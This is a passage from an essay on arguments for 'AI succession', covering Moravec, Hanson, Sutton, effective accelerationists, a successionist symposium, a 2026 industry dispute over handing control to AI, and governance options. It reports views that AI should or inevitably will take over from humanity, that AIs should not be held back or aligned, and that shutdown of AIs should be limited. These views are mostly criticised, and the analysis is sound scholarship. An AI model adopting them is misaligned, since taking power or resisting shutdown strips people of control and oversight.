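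The comparison with racism is weakest before conscious AIs exist. A racist employer wrongs the applicant he turns away, but if we never build artificial successors, there is no one to be wronged. Once billions of conscious AIs exist, a human who denies them any share of land or power merely because they are not human is much more like that employer. People who want the future to stay human therefore have a better case for not creating such beings than for subordinating them afterwards.

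## The arguments that AI would be our descendants and that succession is inevitable

Shiller's case for replacing ourselves with AIs fails if they turn out to be unconscious or miserable. Two other arguments for succession don't depend on how good the AIs' lives would be. One is that AIs would be our descendants, so we shouldn't resent them for taking over any more than we resent our children for doing so. The other is that AIs will take over no matter what we do.

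### A long retirement

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the descent argument its usual name in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In passages collected at organism.earth, he predicts a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he reasoned that humans pass on a biological inheritance through DNA and a cultural one through example, language and books. The cultural inheritance, he argued, already contains far more information and changes much faster. It has so far needed human bodies to carry it, but fully intelligent robots could carry it without us. Because they would learn our skills and absorb our values, Moravec thought we could regard them as "the children of our minds".

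Moravec expected humans, the parents of these machines, to live comfortably. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, from about 1993, he proposed taxing robot-run companies to pay pensions to people who had lost their jobs to automation, and gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. In the 1991 paper, industry moves into space and humans stay on Earth in a nature preserve, which the machines' economy subsidizes. According to *The Futurist* (1999), he later wondered whether humans would end up like the animals in such a preserve, or like pets.

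Moravec did not expect humanity's retirement to last. In the Wired profile *Superhumanism* (1995), Charles Platt asked him what would stop robot-run companies from cheating on their taxes. Moravec suggested that law-abiding companies could suppress the rogues, and that antitrust rules could break up any company that grew dangerously large. Platt said the system still seemed unstable, and Moravec agreed. He expected some company to go bankrupt and leave its research robots unsupervised in space, where competition would make them more and more capable until they wanted the Earth too. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, though he thought the takeover would be "swift and painless" and that the machines might later re-create us in simulations.

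Human pensions are more secure than this, partly because today's workers expect to grow old and want the next generation to support them in turn. A robot will never become an elderly human, so it doesn't have that reason to keep paying.

### Becoming a machine or having one as a child

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, answers the title question of *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) with "Yes, but they will be our children." Surgeons already replace worn-out joints and heart valves, and he expects them eventually to replace parts of the brain and finally all of it, which would turn us into machines. He therefore sees little sense in talking about "us" and "them".

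This confuses surviving as a machine with having machines as children. If surgeons replaced your neurons one at a time and you remained yourself throughout, you would be one of the machines, and nobody would have succeeded you. A child is someone else, who may outlive you. An engineer who builds an AI from scratch has not saved anyone's life, however much the AI resembles the people Minsky hoped to save. The confusion is still common. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told his guests, all of whom worked in AI, that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their minds instead. But uploading would at best let people survive, and people who want children usually want somebody new.

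Minsky saw that mind-children would raise questions that ordinary children don't. He asked what they should know, how many we should produce and who should decide what they are like, but he didn't answer these questions.

### Whether culture is enough to make a descendant

The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that AIs are literally our descendants. He defines your "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your own and your descendants' behaviour, and argues that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least the last ten thousand years. He says developers are now giving AIs our tendencies to value things like laughter, friendship and music, and that AIs will tend to pass these on to the AIs they build. He therefore calls an instinct to fight AIs "a huge evolutionary mistake", and compares it to banning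 space settlement because the settlers' descendants might one day outnumber and kill the people on Earth.

Even if Hanson is right about evolution, we have no duty to do what natural selection favours. People who use contraception act against it, and few think they are making a mistake.

The wide definition of "genes" also leaves out much of what makes descent matter to us. If a teacher's pupils grew up and threw her out of her house, she would take little comfort in having passed her culture on to them. Human children inherit our culture too, so the argument gives us no reason to prefer artificial heirs to them.

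Language models have made cultural inheritance more plausible than it was in 1988, because they learn from a large share of what humans have written. But a system can describe friendship well without wanting friends. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that developers will train AIs to fit into our economy to the claim that AIs will have values like ours.

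The comparison with space settlers works only if the risk is very small. If launching a colony carried a 10 percent risk of killing everyone, as Hubinger thinks AI does, most people would want to delay the launch, even if the settlers were their own grandchildren.

### Fear of AI and fear of the future

Another of Hanson's arguments would apply even if AIs were quite unlike us. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that human values have changed enormously over the last hundred thousand years, roughly as fast as technology and the economy. He expects that rate to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's rate, two centuries of cultural change would take four years. Our human descendants would then also be "unaligned" with us, and we might live long enough to come into conflict with them. Hanson concludes that if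 we accept strange human descendants, we have no good reason to fear artificial ones so much more.

One of Hanson's readers replied that in the scenario people fear from AI, all humans also die. Hanson asks how sure we are that fast-changing human descendants wouldn't kill the generations before them. We can't be certain, but younger adults have always been strong enough to kill the old, and most societies have survived this without difficulty. Moravec told Platt that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before them. But adults die of old age whether or not they have children, whereas in the scenario that worries people, the machines kill both parents and children.

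Carlsmith takes the prediction about changing values more seriously. If human values will drift until the future contains nothing we would care about, even after careful reflection, that would be a reason to influence the future more, whereas Hanson treats it as a reason to accept what comes. Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't stop us from becoming different from them. Carlsmith answers that almost any beings would be glad that nobody had stopped them from having their values, including beings whose only aim was to create suffering. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad of how we turned out. Perhaps a good argument could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, and so given him reason to welcome its abolition. But Hanson can't rely on this answer, because he denies that reasoning caused most of the change.

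Carlsmith admits to some discomfort about controlling what future people will value. A parent who tried to decide every opinion her grandchildren would hold would be a tyrant, but parents can teach honesty without choosing their children's politics.

### Who gives consent

A couple who have a child decide for themselves and don't end anyone else's family line, but building AI successors would affect everyone, including people who wanted no part in it. Moravec told Platt that the market would take care of this, because people could choose whether to buy a housecleaning robot, and later whether to upgrade to one that learns or one that seems conscious. In the same conversation he said that progress "is inflicted on people", as natural evolution is. The second remark seems closer to the truth, because people who buy robots to clean their bathrooms haven't agreed to hand over the planet, even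 if a billion of them do so.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit writes that most humans want their own children to inherit the future, so succession would mainly have to happen through force or trickery. This leaves out the process that *Gradual Disempowerment*, which he co-wrote, describes, in which people lose control through many ordinary choices. Nobody would need to force or deceive them, but they would not have consented to the result.

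### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, thinks our consent will make little difference to whether succession happens. He made the case in a 2023 talk, "AI Succession", and in 2025 he put the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
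2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes in four steps that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. Patel accepted all four. But the conclusion can be uncertain even if each step is likely. If each step has a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 66 percent.

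Sutton's argument may not need its second step, because developers already train capable models without understanding much of how they work. That makes superintelligence more likely but also less reassuring. Sutton told Patel that we should be proud of moving from having children, whose intelligence we don't understand, to designing minds that we do understand, but we make today's models without much of that understanding too.

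The fourth step fits the history of humans and other apes better than it fits human politics, where the cleverest people seldom rule. One reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that clever people have different interests and don't band together against everyone else, and thought AIs might not either. Humans could lose power even if AIs never united against them, as in Moravec's story, where humans are simply in the way of the robots' competition with each other.

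A group can also gain power without wiping out those who have less of it. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas told a conference in Toronto that there was virtually no historical record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. One of Hanson's readers observed that humans have eliminated many less intelligent species, though mostly without intending to. If Sutton's four steps hold, humans could be eliminated in the same way, they could survive without power, or augmented humans could keep control, which would hardly count as succession by AI.

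The first step describes politics as it is now. To show that succession is inevitable, Sutton would have to show that no effective agreement to prevent it will ever form. Countries phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without a world government or a shared view of how to run the world. Those chemicals were easier to give up than superintelligence would be, because substitutes were fairly cheap and superintelligence would be much more tempting. But as long as only a few companies and countries can build the most advanced AI, a small number of governments could restrain it, provided they feared a catastrophe enough and could check on one another. According to Rifat, even the Toronto panel, which included Sutton, agreed that technological progress often looks inevitable although culture and individual decisions can change its course.

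Sutton's claim is easier to defend if he means only that succession will happen eventually. If a ban on superintelligence had a 1 percent chance of failing each year, it would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. But a century's delay would still give people a long time to prepare.

### The appeal to physics

Effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, claim that the laws of nature support their goal. *Should The Future Be Human?* quotes their website: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." One of the movement's founders, who writes as Beff Jezos, draws on the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter can rearrange itself to capture energy from its surroundings and use it to preserve and copy its own structure. Kulveit quotes Jezos's inference that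 the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). Jezos wants the movement to speed up this process. If AIs could capture more energy than we can, replacing us would continue it.

The laws of thermodynamics don't make succession inevitable, because they will hold in a future that humans govern just as they will in one without us. If physics did make succession unavoidable, the process wouldn't need a movement to help it. Energy use is also a poor measure of what is worth having. A forest fire releases a century of stored energy within days, and nobody thinks that makes the fire better than the forest.

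### From "will happen" to "is acceptable"

An inevitable event can still be bad, and its timing can still matter. Everyone now alive will die, for example, but we still build hospitals to help people live longer. Kulveit accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession may happen one day and might even be desirable, then acting as if they had defended the much bolder claim that whatever succession we get by default will be good.

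Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and gave separate reasons for optimism, such as humanity's ancient wish to understand its own mind. He was less careful in the abstract of a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, where he calls AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". The conclusion doesn't follow, because a big step can be terrible.

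Sutton also told Patel that we can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. If so, the descent argument doesn't oblige anyone to welcome them. Patel replied that kinship wouldn't be enough reason to hand over power. The Nazis were human, he said, and we would hesitate to give power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis. When Sutton said he was open to change because the world is in a bad state, Patel answered that Russians who were tired of the tsar in the 1900s would still have been wise to ask what kind of change they would get.

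Sutton's better reply is that trying to control AI is dangerous too. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he finds the arguments for controlling AI "eerily similar" to arguments for controlling people, for instance by restricting their speech. In NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he warns that central authorities could take too much power and become authoritarian. Cremer and Kemp share this fear, although they are willing to consider bans. Sutton prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people and machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. In Toronto he suggested treating some advanced AIs as citizens instead of tools, and said it would be unethical to keep powerful ones as slaves.

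The danger of abuse is real, and it is a strong reason not to give any single body unlimited power over AI, but a much weaker reason to oppose audits, liability laws or a treaty between rival states. Sutton's alternative is also hard to reconcile with his own fourth step. People with different goals cooperate partly because nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else, but Sutton predicts that AIs will become that strong. Hanson expects the law to restrain AIs as it restrains us, but Carlsmith similarly argues that laws that protect humans may stop working once AIs hold most of the hard power.

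Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants. The same standard applies to a company that builds superintelligence before most people have agreed to it.

### Welcoming, preparing or standing aside

If AIs would be our children, we would have reason to care about their welfare and raise them well. Patel suggests teaching them integrity, so that they are honest and refuse harmful requests, without planning their whole future. But a couple who want a child may wait until they can look after one, and parents needn't give their house to a child who threatens to burn it down. So descent gives us a reason to prepare for AI successors, and we could still delay creating them. It would support welcoming succession only if the successors had turned out well and nobody had to die or lose their home to make room for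 them.

If succession is inevitable, we have an even stronger reason to prepare, because preparation can reduce the harm from something we can't prevent. Standing aside makes sense only if resistance could neither delay nor improve succession, or if it would do more harm than good. Sutton argues the latter when he warns about authoritarian control, and how far his warnings apply depends on the specific measure being proposed.

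Some writers go further and treat inevitability as a reason to hurry. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil write that our only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or "to wait for others to initiate it". Even if those were the only options, waiting could give people years to write the tax and property laws that a comfortable retirement would require. Moravec compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. But he also told Platt that designing the machines and the laws for robot companies would be the most important thing humanity ever did, which could be true only if people can still influence the outcome.

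## How the case for AI succession has been received, and how it bears on governance

No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers or the public whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, so the evidence on support for successionism is only anecdotal. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compares what the two groups believe about AI that has experiences, but a person can expect conscious AI and still want humans to outlast it.

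Polling on related questions suggests that most Americans would object to AI succession. In autumn 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 adults about futures that AI companies describe as successes. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI and 68 percent wanted humans to make all major decisions. Humans survive in those futures, so people who reject them would presumably also reject a future without humans.

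The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that promotes moral concern for more kinds of beings, has surveyed Americans with the same questionnaire since 2021. *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) reports that 85 percent of the latest respondents wanted sentient AI to be subservient to humans, and 31 percent supported legal rights for AI. Yet 63 percent agreed that AI deserves respect, down from about 75 percent in 2021. Many people would apparently treat AIs decently but not accept them as equals, much less as humanity's successors. Because people tend to agree with survey statements whatever they say, true support for AI rights may be even lower.

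### The "Worthy Successor" symposium

The most detailed anecdotes come from an invitation-only symposium that Daniel Faggella held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Sigal Samuel, who could name only the keynote speakers, describes it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could be "just a tool for us". Faggella called him brave and told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

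Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The audience applauded loudly. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said it would be okay if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. A biologist preferred merging with AI, though he expected only a select group of people to make it through. Other guests wanted to improve the human species and preserve some version of it.

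Samuel concludes that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. She points out that the symposium was attended by employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and by people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. But attending doesn't imply agreement, as Carson's presence shows. Samuel also mentions that Sam Altman once told the founder of effective accelerationism "you cannot outaccelerate me", but Altman was boasting about speed, and someone can want AI to advance quickly without wanting it to replace humans.

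Other observers think the view is rare. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, said that few people hold it but that they are "positioned in stations of great influence", according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports overhearing people in San Francisco say that all humans could acceptably disappear if something better took our place, but doubts that this is a common position. Some of its sympathisers are well known. When a journalist asked Richard Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", as Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* recounts. Even Elon Musk, who took humanity's side against Larry Page in 2015, has since called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".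 (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software.)

These reports establish that some people with money or technical influence hold the view, but we can't tell from them whether 1 percent of AI researchers share it or 20 percent.

Samuel wants opponents of succession to develop a new humanism. The usual humanist answer, which she finds in Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, is that we should stay as we are and use technology to cure disease, not to enhance ourselves. She thinks this is inadequate because humans have never stopped changing; farming, for example, altered the shape of our jaws. A better humanism would specify which changes to embrace and which to refuse. She starts from the idea that value is always value *to* someone, "and we're valuable to us". This is close to Bernard Williams's defence of the human prejudice, and it explains why we needn't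 step aside for a being that is better by some cosmic standard. But conscious AIs would be valuable to themselves too, so the principle doesn't settle what we would owe them.

### Why the idea might appeal to people who build AI

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit suggests why successionism might spread whether or not it is true. He notes that most people who work on making AI more capable know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but also want to think of themselves as good. Holding both thoughts is uncomfortable, and the prospect of human skills becoming obsolete adds a kind of grief. They will therefore be drawn to any story in which their work is heroic, history is on their side and the future turns out well.

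Successionism provides such a story, and Kulveit thinks its ingredients were already available. Misanthropy makes the loss of humanity seem smaller, the fight against racism offers a model for treating loyalty to humans as bigotry, and talk of inevitability makes defeat seem like destiny. Chatbots may also spread the idea, because a chatbot character that persuades users it is conscious can get them to protect and promote it. Kulveit says people more often relieve the discomfort by telling themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better for the good guys to build AI first, than by adopting successionism.

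The theory predicts that successionism is most common among people who build advanced AI and believe it is dangerous. Nobody has tested this. Even if the prediction held, the reason could be that people who already like the idea of machines taking over are more likely to go into AI. Hans Moravec, for example, seems to have had little need for comfort, since he looked forward to machines as our "mind children".

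One reader objected that Kulveit was psychologizing his opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a similar essay about AI safety, since people who warn of extinction can also cast themselves as heroes. Kulveit replied that he had some similar concerns about the spread of doom. He had said at the outset that he would not examine whether successionist claims were true, although he believes they are false and dangerous.

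Explaining why a belief spreads doesn't refute it, just as showing that a company benefits from a warning doesn't refute the warning. To refute Shiller's argument for artificial successors, a critic has to show that a premise is false or that the conclusion doesn't follow. But such an explanation can reduce the weight we give to other people's agreement. If AI engineers would find succession attractive whether or not it was good, their enthusiasm is little evidence that it is good. The same goes for agreement among safety campaigners, to the extent that similar pressures act on them.

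### Warning of extinction while accepting successors

Émile Torres suspects that some people who warn of extinction would be content with the right successors. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* goes further, accusing Silicon Valley billionaires of deliberately confusing the public debate.

Torres's criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky shows how hard it is to establish that someone intends to mislead. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* notes that Yudkowsky once predicted that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. The failed prediction is a reason to distrust his forecasts, but it doesn't show what sort of future he would accept. His essay on the fragility of value is better evidence for Torres, because its argument is compatible with nonhuman successors who have the right values. Still, someone who expects a badly aimed AI to kill everyone soon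 can sincerely campaign against that and also hope that our distant descendants will not be biological. Showing that such a person intends to mislead would require evidence that they know listeners misunderstand them and prefer not to correct the misunderstanding.

The ambiguity matters even if nobody intends it. Campaigners who want humans to remain and those who want good successors can both support a pause on superintelligence today. Once engineers learn to give an AI good values, only those who want humans to remain will want to keep the pause. Connor Williams already thinks the alliance is a mistake. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), he argues that humanists should lead instead of effective altruists, who in his view have too many ties to the AI industry and too little objection to AI taking charge of the future.

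### The dispute of November 2026

A week later, the heads of the leading AI companies were arguing in public about handing decisions to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills relied on people familiar with internal discussions and on past remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. In February, Amodei had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that humans should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions than AI. A spokesperson said that Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

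Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman called the idea terrible. Amodei responded to the Axios report the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. The Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) explains Amodei's distinction between AI that governs society, which he opposes, and AI that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

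*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei also complained that his rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". He has a point, since all these companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision. But the complaint doesn't show that his own company would keep humans in charge.

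The dispute was about control, and none of the executives proposed that humans should die out. A hospital that lets an AI read its scans has delegated a task and can go back to using doctors. A country that lets an AI make its laws, with no means of taking the power back, has handed over control, and its citizens are disempowered even if they live long and pleasant lives. Replacement goes further, because no citizens are left. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover. That figure is one writer's guess and does not measure support for succession.

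Some people in the AI industry expect a handover to AI without wanting one. An employee of a leading AI company told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls this expectation the "silent consensus". In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says people in the industry share an intuition that a handover is inevitable, but don't necessarily think it would be good. Ball disagrees that it is inevitable. He argues that people who held this view five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has. He admits he could be wrong if companies run entirely by AI start to outcompete those run by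 humans.

People who favour handing over more decisions to AI often cite self-driving cars. They argue that once these cars crash less often than human drivers, insisting on driving yourself needlessly endangers others. The analogy supports delegating tasks much better than it supports handing over control, because everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better and the passenger still chooses where to go. A government has to decide how much liberty to give up for safety, or how much the young should pay to support the old, and there is no agreed measure for showing that an AI decides such things better.

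Delegation can nevertheless lead to handover without anyone choosing it. A minister may keep the legal power to reject an AI's advice on the budget, but if she can no longer understand the budget, she has little basis for using that power. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance or politics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks that every plan for keeping humans in charge alongside superintelligence is either unstable or worse than handover, so the only real alternative to handover is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, executives who reject handover while racing to build superintelligence have not said how they would avoid it.

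### What a law against extinction leaves undecided

The goal of preventing extinction assumes that extinction would be bad. Some people, whom Torres calls "pro-extinctionists", think it would be better if humans were gone. They can still condemn an AI that kills eight billion people, and Shiller also rules out force. Laws against that outcome therefore don't depend on settling the argument about succession.

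The assumption matters more when leaders have to give something up to avoid the risk. In the race game described earlier, a state that counts replacement as no loss (D = 0) restrains itself only when the probability of catastrophe reaches 40 percent. The public therefore has reason to ask whether the people who decide how much risk to take regard the worst outcome as a loss.

Preventing extinction is also compatible with permanently handing power to AI. An agency charged only with preventing extinction would have no grounds to object to a superintelligence that ruled kindly over every living person. The Sanders–Casar bill avoids this gap by covering the disempowerment of humanity as well as its destruction. Lawmakers who care about self-government need to protect it explicitly in the law, because a mandate to prevent extinction doesn't cover it.

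Beyond preventing mass death, people want different things from AI policy. Some want humans to stay in charge, some want good successors, and some want to protect AIs that may be conscious. These aims recommend different rules:

| Question | Keep humans in charge | Produce good successors | Protect conscious AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| May people shut down an AI? | Yes, always | Until it has proved worthy | Only for a serious reason, if it may be conscious |
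| Should AIs gain political power? | No | Eventually | Not necessarily, but they need legal protection |
| When may a pause on superintelligence end? | When people can reliably control it, if ever | When developers can tell good successors from bad ones | When developers can detect and prevent suffering |

Someone who wants humans in charge would consider it essential to require developers to train AIs to accept being shut down. Samuel reports that successionists think it wrong to hold back AIs that could become our moral superiors, or even to align them with human values. Someone who cares about the welfare of AIs might accept the requirement for now but worry about training a conscious being not to mind its own death.

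A ban on sentient AI would create different alliances. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 69 percent of respondents supported a global ban on developing sentience in AI. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) mentions a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who favours a ban because he fears creating artificial suffering. People who want to keep humans in charge might also support it, since nobody could then demand rights for AIs. But the ban would still allow people to build an unconscious superintelligence. If one escaped control and replaced us, the result would be what Bostrom calls a Disneyland without children, an advanced civilisation with nobody conscious in it. Both successionists and their opponents regard that as a disaster, so anyone who supports the ban has a reason to support limits on unconscious AI too.

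Kulveit allows that some future version of humanity may want to hand over power to AI, but thinks people could first become much wiser, both individually and together. A law prohibiting irreversible transfers of power to AI would leave the decision to those wiser people. It would still permit delegation, as long as people kept the knowledge and the means to take a task back. A successionist who wants good successors and doesn't mind waiting could support such a law.
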